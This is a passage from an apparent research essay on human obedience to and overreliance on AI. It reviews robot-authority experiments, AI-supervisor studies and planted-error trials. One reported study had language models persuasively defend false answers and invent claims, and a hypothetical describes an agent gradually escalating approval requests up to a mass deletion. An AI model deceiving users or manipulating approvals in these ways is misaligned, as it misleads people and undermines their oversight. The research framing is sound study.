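If engaged followership is right, people will defer to an AI system when they share its declared purpose. Suppose two hospitals install the same software for deciding which patients can go home. One tells its doctors the software will free beds for sicker patients, and the other says it will cut costs. Doctors who care about the first goal and dislike the second would accept more of the software's wrong recommendations in the first hospital, although it looks and performs the same in both. They would also resist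 the recommendations more when they feel close to the patient.

If Milgram's participants continued because they wanted to avoid a confrontation, people should find it much easier to refuse an ordinary chatbot than the participants found it to refuse the experimenter, since they can ignore its advice or close the window without embarrassment. Refusing would be harder if they had to answer to another person for it. A warehouse worker who overrides a scheduling program, for example, may have to explain himself to his manager, and he might follow the program to avoid that conversation. Some people may also feel rude contradicting a polite chatbot, which would make refusing harder for them.

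The theory of the agentic state predicts that people will defer more when they can hand over responsibility. A loan officer would question a credit score less if her bank told her that the system makes the decision and the bank is responsible for it, and more if she had to sign each refusal herself. This is close to Cummings's worry that software can act as a moral buffer.

Gradual escalation would matter most for AI agents that ask for approval as they work. A user might let an agent read his files, then edit a few, then reorganise a folder, and eventually approve a mass deletion that he would have refused if the agent had asked for it at the start. This could happen without any influence from the agent's apparent authority or stated purpose.

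Premise 2 therefore depends on which explanation is right. It is most plausible if Milgram was right about the agentic state, because people would have to see someone as a legitimate authority before becoming that person's instruments. Some research on AI starts from a similar idea. For example, the preprint *When Humans Obey AI* defines obedience to AI partly as a tendency to see AI systems as legitimate authorities. If engaged followership is right, a laboratory coat affects only people who value what it stands for. If participants mainly wanted to avoid a scene, the experimenter's presence in the room mattered more than his scientific appearance. An AI system could then seem as authoritative as he did and still be much easier to refuse.

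## Whether people treat machines as authorities

Premise 3 of the argument about AI is that AI systems appear to have authority, or soon will. Milgram's data can't test this, because a person always gave the instructions in his laboratory. Later researchers have put robots, algorithms and ChatGPT in that role, and many participants have complied.

People who obey a robot in a laboratory may be obeying the researcher who put it there. In Caspar's experiment with real shocks, participants heard recorded orders over headphones and followed about two thirds of them. The orders obviously came from Caspar, so nobody concluded that participants saw the headphones as an authority. The researcher's role is easier to overlook when the machine has a face and talks.

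### A robot in the experimenter's place

In 2023, Grzyb, Dolinski and their colleague Konrad Maj published a version of Milgram's experiment in which a humanoid robot gave the instructions. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 20 people took instructions from the robot and 20 from a professor. The team used its usual short procedure, with ten buttons ending at 150 volts and an actor as the learner.

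In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90 percent) pressed all ten buttons. With the professor, one person refused at the seventh button and one at the ninth. With the robot, both refusals came at the eighth. Maj said that, as far as his team knew, no earlier study had shown that people will hurt someone when a robot tells them to.

The matching percentages don't show that the robot was as effective as the professor, because the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everyone also complies with this short procedure, as they did when the team compared a male and a female professor, so any difference would be hard to detect.

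We also can't tell from the experiment whose authority the participants accepted. They had come to a university laboratory and met a machine that the university had evidently programmed to run its study. A participant who assumed that the professors wouldn't let their robot electrocute anyone was trusting the professors rather than the robot. It would have helped to include a third group that received the same instructions on a printed card. If that group had pressed the buttons just as often, the robot's presence would have made no difference to how often people pressed them.

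### Robot coaches and tedious work

People's responses can vary more when the task is merely boring. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked participants to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. Participants could practise until they felt ready for a test. A coach gave them feedback and urged them to keep practising the first four times they tried to move on. The prompts imitated Milgram's, from "Please continue with practice" to a final one saying that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth attempt ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers measured how long people carried on after first trying to leave.

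Sixty civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and just under 10 minutes with either of two robots. Ninety-one cadets at the US Air Force Academy averaged 27.6 minutes with a human and between about 8 and 11 minutes with three robots. Although the cadets had learned to follow a chain of command, they were no more obedient to robots than the civilians.

Participants didn't continue significantly longer for any one of the three robots than for the others, though the robots looked very different. One was a small humanoid that scored 46 out of 100 on a scale of human likeness. Another was a modified robot vacuum cleaner that scored less than 1. The third, used only with the cadets, was a humanoid about six feet tall. This is a problem for premise 2, since a six-foot humanoid should look more like an authority than a vacuum cleaner. But all the robots had the same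 synthetic voice and introduced themselves as "Alex", and how a machine talks may matter more than its shape.

The human coaches had advantages besides being human. The civilians' coach was Satterfield, one of the researchers. The cadets' coach was in her fourth year at the academy, and most of those eligible to take part were first-years, so she probably outranked most of them. The robots' only standing came from the experimenter's introduction.

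Haring and colleagues call the experimenter the "true" authority figure and describe the coaches' authority as delegated. They had no group that practised without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the ten minutes was due to the robot. Some participants may also have believed the coach. The second prompt told them that they could improve their performance, which gave them a reason to practise more as well as an order.

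Maj, Grzyb, Dolinski and a colleague used an even duller task in an experiment published in 2025. According to SWPS University, participants changed the extensions of computer files while a robot or a human urged them on whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. Sixty-three percent obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the human. Participants also worked more slowly for the robot, changing 224 files on average compared with 355 for the human, so some of those counted as obedient to the robot may have been quietly resisting it. Earlier experiments at the University of Manitoba, where the task comes from, found a wider gap, with 86 percent obeying a human and 46 percent obeying a small humanoid robot.

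These experiments are better than the shock study at detecting differences between humans and robots, but they are further from Milgram's question of whether people will obey orders that go against their conscience. Someone who renames files for another twenty minutes is only giving up his time.

### Following a robot through smoke

In 2016, Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged emergency. Participants first followed the robot to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Then smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot directed people to an exit they hadn't used before, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

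In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Science in Poland reports that most people decided to follow it there. Robinette and colleagues say only that most people did not safely leave the way they had come in, which would include anyone who stood and waited.

Here too, people had reasons to trust those responsible for the machine. The researchers had told them to follow the robot, and people can reasonably expect a building's safety equipment to have been tested. But the participants were not obeying in Milgram's sense, because they wanted to get out and the robot seemed able to lead them to the exit. Their mistake was to keep trusting the robot after its behavior had given them reason to doubt it.

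That points to a difference between authority to command and authority as an expert, which talk of "machine authority" tends to hide. Authority to command is a right to be obeyed. Football players must obey a referee who awards a penalty, even when they know he got it wrong. Authority as an expert is a reason to be believed. People may defer to a weather forecaster because of it, but they don't have to obey a forecast, and someone who can see rain through the window may ignore a prediction of sunshine. Noticing an error therefore removes an expert's authority on that point, but it doesn't remove a referee's authority to command.

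### Robots in charge

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, offer an explanation for why experiments on robot authority disagree: people comply with a robot in power only if they accept its power as legitimate. They ran three preregistered experiments with 431 people in total. In the first two, they varied whether a robot or a human was in charge, and whether the leader's competence and a fair procedure justified the position. People complied more with a robot whose power was legitimate than with one whose power wasn't. In the third, people saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot.

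In these experiments, the robot's power was control over final decisions and bonuses, which the researchers had given it. The robots were also mostly virtual. The bigger problem for our question is that competence was part of what made a leader legitimate. Participants had to make uncertain decisions about allocating resources, and it is sensible to follow someone who is good at that even if you have no duty to obey them. Higher compliance with a competent robot could therefore be deference to its skill, obedience, or both.

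An experiment by Saunderson and a colleague suggests that putting a robot in charge can make it less persuasive. Saunderson describes the experiment in Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*. People made a first guess in tests of attention and memory, and then a robot called Pepper suggested an answer. In one version, Pepper was a fellow test-taker. In the other, it welcomed people to "my study" and acted as the experimenter. People changed their answers more for the fellow test-taker. The questions were factual, and being in charge didn't make the robot more likely to be right. It may have made people suspicious or annoyed.

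Other studies also found resistance to robots that give orders. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024), the 335 participants were less accepting of a robot when it used a command. But *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier work and calls the findings on robot authority mixed. In one experiment it describes, people working with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority.

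### AI supervisors who ask for right and wrong things

Most people who take instructions from a machine at work get them from software without a body. In 2024, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott reported four experiments, with 1,701 participants, on how people respond to unethical instructions from a supervisor. People followed these instructions less when they came from an AI than from a human, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. The difference also appeared in an experiment with money at stake.

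This is closer to Milgram's question than the work on robot coaches, because a superior was asking for something wrong. It counts against the idea that people will obey a machine as readily as a human authority. It doesn't show that they will reliably refuse, since people could follow an AI less often than a human and still follow it quite often.

In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people also follow machine supervisors less than human ones when asked to do something good. This is a reason to doubt that people are simply more careful about ethics when a machine gives the instructions. Participants in China imagined working for a company and said how much they would donate, volunteer or walk for charity. A human manager or an algorithm then recommended a specific amount, usually a generous one,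 and participants could change their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first answer towards the recommendation, with 100 percent meaning they adopted it exactly.

| What the supervisor recommended | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering for the environment | 67% | 34% |
| Walking to raise money for disabled people | 64% | 45% |
| Donating to a colleague in trouble | 102% | 67% |
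| Donating towards a sick child's surgery | 72% | 47% |
| Volunteering at a children's home | 72% | 42% |

(In the third row, people with a human manager went slightly beyond the recommendation on average.)

Xu and colleagues think people worry less about what an AI supervisor will think of them than a human one. They tested this in another experiment by telling some participants that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and others that it would evaluate only their work. The first group moved 61 percent of the way to the recommended donation and the second group 26 percent. The difference between the human manager and the algorithm was significant only in the first group, where participants moved 72 percent of the way for the manager and 50 percent for the algorithm.

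So an algorithm that was going to judge the donation had about twice the influence of the average supervisor who wasn't going to judge it. People seem to be responding to power over their careers, which a company can give to an algorithm. But in the experiment about the colleague in trouble, fear of judgement accounted for only about a ninth of the gap between human and AI.

In the last experiment, participants whose AI supervisor introduced itself with "Hi! I'm Archie" moved 62 percent of the way, compared with 42 percent for an algorithm that the researchers described in the third person. The name and friendly greeting made a difference here, and all of Haring's robots had both, which may help explain why the robots' shape mattered so little.

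But the bonuses and weekends these participants gave up were imaginary. People predict their own behavior badly in this kind of situation, and participants who promised a fictional manager 416 hours of volunteering did not have to work them. The results are better evidence of how people think they should respond to a boss than of what they would do.

### A rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) used real money and a current language model. They point out that people can trust an AI as a tool without thinking it has any right to tell them what to do. To isolate belief in that right, they needed a rule that nobody had a practical reason to follow.

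In their task, participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost 12 coins. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody, and participants had to show they understood how the payments worked. The researchers told 487 people that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 490 that another user of the same research website had.

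About 64 percent of each group followed the rule. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, and with this many participants a true difference of more than about six points is unlikely. Participants did notice who had set the rule. They felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user, and those given ChatGPT's rule mostly disagreed that a real person had set it.

This result doesn't show that ChatGPT has much authority, because the comparison was with an anonymous stranger on the internet, whom nobody is obliged to obey either. In earlier experiments with the same task, where the experimenter set the rule, about 58 percent of participants followed it. If compliance is much the same for a researcher, a stranger and a chatbot, people are probably responding to the rule itself, or to the researchers who put it on the screen.

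ChatGPT's part in the experiment was also very small. The researchers wrote the rule themselves, then described the task to GPT-5 mini in 100 separate chats and asked whether it would impose the rule. The answer was yes in 45. Participants never communicated with the model. An experiment in which a model gives its own instructions and argues with people who refuse would be a much better test of premise 3.

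The result fits what Xu and colleagues found. Nobody was watching or judging the participants, and in Xu's experiment the difference between human and AI supervisors also faded when the supervisor wasn't going to judge the donation. Haring's participants, by contrast, had a human coach who could see them trying to leave. Humans may have an advantage over machines as authorities mainly when there is someone to disappoint. The theory that Milgram's participants were avoiding a confrontation would predict this.

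### A shift, a diagnosis and a piece of advice

Suppose a warehouse's scheduling program assigns a worker the late shift on Sunday. He thinks this is unfair because he worked last Sunday too, but he turns up. He has the shift only because the program assigned it to him, so there is no claim for him to believe or doubt. This is authority to command, and it belongs to his employer. He would ignore the same message if a stranger ran the program and sent it, and he would disregard the schedule if his manager told him to. The program can still get him to do something he objects to, particularly if it records who refuses. Changing that requires changing the company's rules, for instance by letting workers turn down a shift without giving a reason.

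A diagnostic tool, like the one that marks the radiologist's scan as clear, has only an expert's authority. If she sees a tumour that it missed, it loses that authority, at least for that scan. A hospital can add its own authority to give orders by requiring doctors to follow the tool. A doctor who then signed off a result she still thought was wrong would be much closer to Milgram's participants, but she would be obeying the hospital rather than the tool.

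The chatbot is the hardest case. Suppose a woman asks one whether to leave her husband. No employer or hospital backs the answer, and she can end the chat at any time. The chatbot has no right to be obeyed, so any authority it has must come from her belief that it gives good advice. Her belief is harder to check than a diagnosis, because nobody has a record of how often the chatbot has been right about marriages.

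People seem fairly cautious about moral advice from AI when researchers ask them. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that more than 2,600 people in four studies trusted such advice less when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. But trusting an AI less than a human adviser won't protect someone who has no human adviser to ask.

How people rate an AI also doesn't always match how they respond to it. In experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, reported by Georgia Tech, people gave human-sounding AI higher ratings but were more likely to "obey" robotic-sounding AI. The first experiment used trivia questions, so "believe" would be a better word there. A flat mechanical voice may suggest a machine that looks up facts, which is a reason to believe its answers to trivia questions but not its advice about a marriage.

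There is good evidence that many people will follow a machine's instructions when an institution has put it in charge, though usually less than they would follow a human in the same position. The evidence that a machine can have its own authority to command is very weak, because all the machines in these experiments had researchers or an employer behind them. A proper test would need a machine whose authority doesn't come from any person or organisation. Chang, Rea and colleagues set out to build such a robot in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*.

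Authority as an expert is more plausible for AI. No institution has to grant it, and the evacuation study suggests that a machine can keep it after an obvious mistake. But one study of 26 people following a robot through smoke isn't enough to estimate how often people believe an AI system when it is wrong. For that we need experiments in which researchers give people wrong answers from an AI and count how many they accept.

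## Measuring overreliance on AI

Researchers can measure overreliance by planting wrong answers in an AI system's output and counting how many of them people accept. The rate at which people agree with the system is not enough on its own. Suppose a translator accepts 95 of 100 suggestions from a translation program. If exactly those 95 are good, she is using the program perfectly. If only 60 of the 100 are good, she has accepted at least 35 bad ones.

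Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. This definition is loose because it covers both a translator who uses a good program well and one who accepts bad translations. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts for governments, uses the same term for trusting AI output without enough scrutiny, but someone who checks too little may still accept only right answers. Article 14 doesn't mention obedience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation.

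### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Researchers usually define overreliance by its results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure it, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. An experiment therefore needs to measure both the share of incorrect advice that people accept and the share of correct advice that they reject. Either measurement alone is misleading, because someone who ignores the AI never accepts incorrect advice, and someone who accepts everything never rejects correct advice.

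Accepting a wrong answer from an AI also doesn't make the result worse if the person would have given the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore record a person's first answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as starting with the right answer and switching after getting wrong advice. If the first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

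In a hypothetical case, a clerk decides whether each of 100 insurance claims is fraudulent, and an AI system gives the right answer on 80 of them.

| Right answers | AI right (80 claims) | AI wrong (20 claims) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Clerk with the AI | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

When the clerk uses the AI, she agrees with it on 90 claims, of which both get 76 right and 14 wrong. She rejects 4 of its 80 right answers (5 percent) and accepts 14 of its 20 wrong ones (70 percent). But she would have got 6 of those 20 claims wrong alone, so using the AI adds 8 errors there and removes 20 on the other 80 claims.

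Whether she relies on the AI too much depends on her job. If her employer wants as many correct decisions as possible, the arrangement works well, and she does slightly better than the AI. If her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, as an overseer's is, she now catches 6 instead of 14, and the rise in her overall accuracy hides this. Counting correct decisions also ignores that one missed error can do more harm than many correct decisions do good.

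Whether the AI helps the clerk overall also depends on how often it is wrong. She gains one right answer for every four claims it gets right and loses two for every five it gets wrong. If she treated a less accurate system the same way, her gains and losses would be equal when it was right about 62 percent of the time, and below that she would do better alone. Many experimenters make their AI wrong on at least half of the questions, so their participants may be using habits that would help them with a more accurate system.

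When the answer is a number, people can accept advice in part. Psychologists study this with what they call the judge-advisor framework, in which one person makes an estimate, hears advice and then gives a final estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how AI researchers took the framework over from studies of human advice. A common measure is

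weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a builder thinks a job will take 40 hours, an AI system estimates 60, and he settles on 55. He has moved 15 of the 20 hours towards the advice, so he gave it a weight of 0.75. The weight would be 0 if he ignored the advice and 1 if he adopted it completely. Xu and colleagues used essentially this measure, as a percentage, in their experiments with AI supervisors.

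Whether a weight of 0.75 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the builder and the AI are. The advice cut the builder's error from 18 hours to 3 if the job takes 58 hours, but raised it from 2 hours to 13 if the job takes 42. Over many jobs, if his errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on the AI's advice is his error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A weight of 0.75 is then right if his variance is three times the AI's, so that his typical error is about 1.7 times as large.

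### Planted errors in reasoning problems

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Those working alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right,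 while those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it wasn't.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The most striking figure, 79.8 percent, covers only people who had chosen to ask the chatbot. Across all the questions it was set to answer wrongly, whether or not people asked, they took its wrong answer about 42 percent of the time. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, since the wrong answer was the tempting one, so the fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

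Access to the chatbot also improved accuracy overall, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. On average across the two kinds of question, people with access got about 51 percent right, compared with 46 percent for people without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their figures also don't measure how much scrutiny people applied, because they count someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the answer.

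The participants were not good at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the second experiment, those with no time limit followed 80.3 percent of the right answers and 74.6 percent of the wrong ones. In the first, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 percent against 65), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong advice. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right.

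### An AI system that argues for the wrong answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

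In the second experiment, 128 students never learned whether their answers were right. An adviser that had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations persuaded students in 89 percent of the final ones, compared with 90 percent for an adviser that had been right all four times. But the researchers had picked a question for the final conversation that the student was very unsure about, with an average confidence of 23 percent, so many students were giving up little more than a guess.

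The third experiment, with 420 students, was a much harder test for the AI. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

| Earlier advice in the conversations | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
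| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between the two no-feedback figures could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people learned to resist the bad adviser, but the good adviser's record made them easier to mislead when that adviser later argued for something false.

This is overreliance in the strict sense, because these students had the right answer and gave it up. But the questions were so hard that students in the first two experiments got only about half of them right, little better than chance, so they had reason to doubt even their confident answers. The AI was also trying to change their minds, which an ordinary diagnostic tool doesn't do when it makes a mistake. Both details make the result less alarming, and the second makes the experiment better evidence about systems that mislead people deliberately than about systems that make mistakes unintentionally.

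Jones and colleagues also compared an AI adviser, this time GPT-5, with human participants who gave advice under the same instructions. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 percent of conversations and with the human in 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the adviser defended the person's existing view. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded people of a false answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for human advisers. People were not told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94 percent of those talking to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI.

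### Doctors with wrong advice

Students answering puzzles have little at stake and no training in the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

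Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent and the other group 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include doctors who may never have seen the errors.

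The trial had no group without AI. Doctors in the comparison group got ChatGPT's unaltered advice, which may have improved their scores. Part of the 14-point difference between the groups could come from that improvement, so we can't tell how much worse doctors did with the erroneous advice than they would have done alone.

A 2024 trial suggests that doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which researchers gave 50 doctors in American-style family, internal and emergency medicine up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model.

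The doctors were a mix of attending physicians and residents, the senior and junior grades in the American system. Those who used the model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who worked without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who used the model either rejected much of its output or asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

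The largest drops in accuracy come from an earlier experiment on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The experiment didn't use a real AI product, and a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be a poor one.

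Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of them. That acceptance rate is much lower than in most of the planted-error experiments, but still high enough to hurt patients.

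### A robot's random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) raised the imagined stakes much further in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, where they asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of drone strikes, and urged them to take the task seriously.

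In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and say how sure they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and the 423 participants in an online version did so 67.3 percent of the time. In the laboratory, 72.1 percent of first answers were right, but after the robot disagreed only 53.8 percent of final answers were. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. (UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) says that about two-thirds of people let the robot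 change their minds. The figures in the paper are shares of decisions, and most participants probably switched in some rounds and stood firm in others.)

A robot that disagrees at random with someone who is right 72 percent of the time will be wrong in 72 percent of those disagreements. But participants couldn't know the advice was this bad, because they never learned whether any answer was right. Those who switched had on average been only about 50 percent confident in their first answer, and online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If you have half forgotten a picture and think your partner has a better memory, it makes sense to trust your partner's answer. Their mistake was to think so highly of a robot that had told them it could be wrong and had given them no evidence of skill.

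Holbrook and colleagues considered whether participants were deferring to the robot as an authority, but their data better support the view that participants were relying on its competence, because those who thought it was more intelligent switched more often. Other motives may also have contributed. The experiment is therefore less like Milgram's than its subject suggests. Participants who switched from "civilians" to "enemies" and fired had usually come to think, with some doubt, that the target was an enemy, so they weren't following a robot's instruction to kill people they believed were civilians.

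When the advice is about morality rather than memory, people in the military seem more sceptical. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. They were writing about their own decisions, though, and people who follow advice blindly may not notice or admit it.

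### When people ignore good advice

Before chatbots, psychologists worried that people trusted machines too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this "algorithm aversion". Other researchers later found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect called "algorithm appreciation".

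*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that underreliance is still common. It combines ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. The AI systems were right 77 percent of the time. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34 percent of cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. They kept their answer in 80 percent of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

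The first situation arose in 21 percent of all cases and the second in 13 percent. By rough arithmetic, people ignored correct advice from the AI in about 14 of every 100 cases and followed wrong advice in fewer than 3. In these tasks, ignoring correct advice therefore led to about five times as many wrong answers as following wrong advice.

Other recent experiments found smaller imbalances in the same direction. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI help missed 3.9 percent of their chances to take a correct answer from the AI and abandoned their own correct answer 1.7 percent of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

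It would be easy to read that last result as simple underreliance, but these participants also accepted most of the AI's errors. Both rates are needed, and it matters whose decisions they cover:

| Experiment | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Decisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 7% | 80% | Only when people consulted the chatbot |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 28% | 61% | All |
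| Berger and colleagues | 66% | 20% | Only when people first disagreed with the AI |

The differences listed in the last column explain some of the variation. People who ask for help are probably unsure, while people who have already committed to a different answer have a reason to defend it. The form of the advice may matter too. In most of Berger's datasets, the AI gave only a label or a probability. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare statement of the "correct" answer, the share of students who gave up a right answer fell from 42 to 17 percent, close to Berger's 20 percent. If the form of the advice explains this drop, older experiments with simple classifiers underestimate how often people will accept wrong advice from a chatbot that can argue for its answer.

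A missing baseline can also make people look more gullible than they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) concludes that people who saw a model's outputs relied on it too much, since they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet on the 76 questions the model got wrong, they scored 5.3 points higher than people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had low confidence on the questions, and people may have found them just as hard.

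In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no automation bias, meaning that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. That counts against the idea that officials are especially inclined to defer to machines. But an official who accepts bad advice equally from software and from colleagues would also show no automation bias on this test, and would still be a poor safeguard.

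Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on humans working with AI in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The invented clerk, who beat both, therefore did unusually well. The average can't show whether overreliance or underreliance caused the shortfall, because a team does worse than a good AI when people reject the AI's right answers, and worse than good people when they accept its wrong ones.

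### How far the experiments reach

In many settings, people accept wrong advice and do worse than they would have without it, and the same people often reject advice that would have helped. The evidence on how often this happens in real work is much weaker.

Experimenters need many AI errors to measure overreliance, so they plant far more than a useful product would make. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people admitted ignorance less often when they had AI advice, but its questions were designed so that the AI was almost always wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the effect might differ with a mostly reliable system. It could be stronger or weaker. Someone who sees one error a month has good reason to trust the system, but may also be less prepared for the error when it comes.

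Planted errors can also fall on questions that people would have answered correctly, whereas real errors tend to fall on hard ones. In Berger's data, when the AI wrongly disagreed with one person, a second person who hadn't seen its answer agreed with the AI 53 percent of the time. So a human check would often have failed in those cases even if nobody had relied on the AI.

The tasks were also short. Conversations in Jones's first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and Qazi's doctors worked from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static text or structured tasks. Many of the other participants were students or people recruited online. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are older than the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes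 of the kind these experiments planted, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which suggests that the doctors didn't copy the AI wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a bad recommendation.

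The biggest gap is that these experiments did not test oversight. Participants were trying to get their own answers right with an AI as their adviser, whereas an overseer may have to watch a system act by itself for hours and stop it when something goes wrong. An overseer might look harder for mistakes than a student answering a quiz question, or might stop looking after a week without any.

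## Why people accept wrong advice from AI

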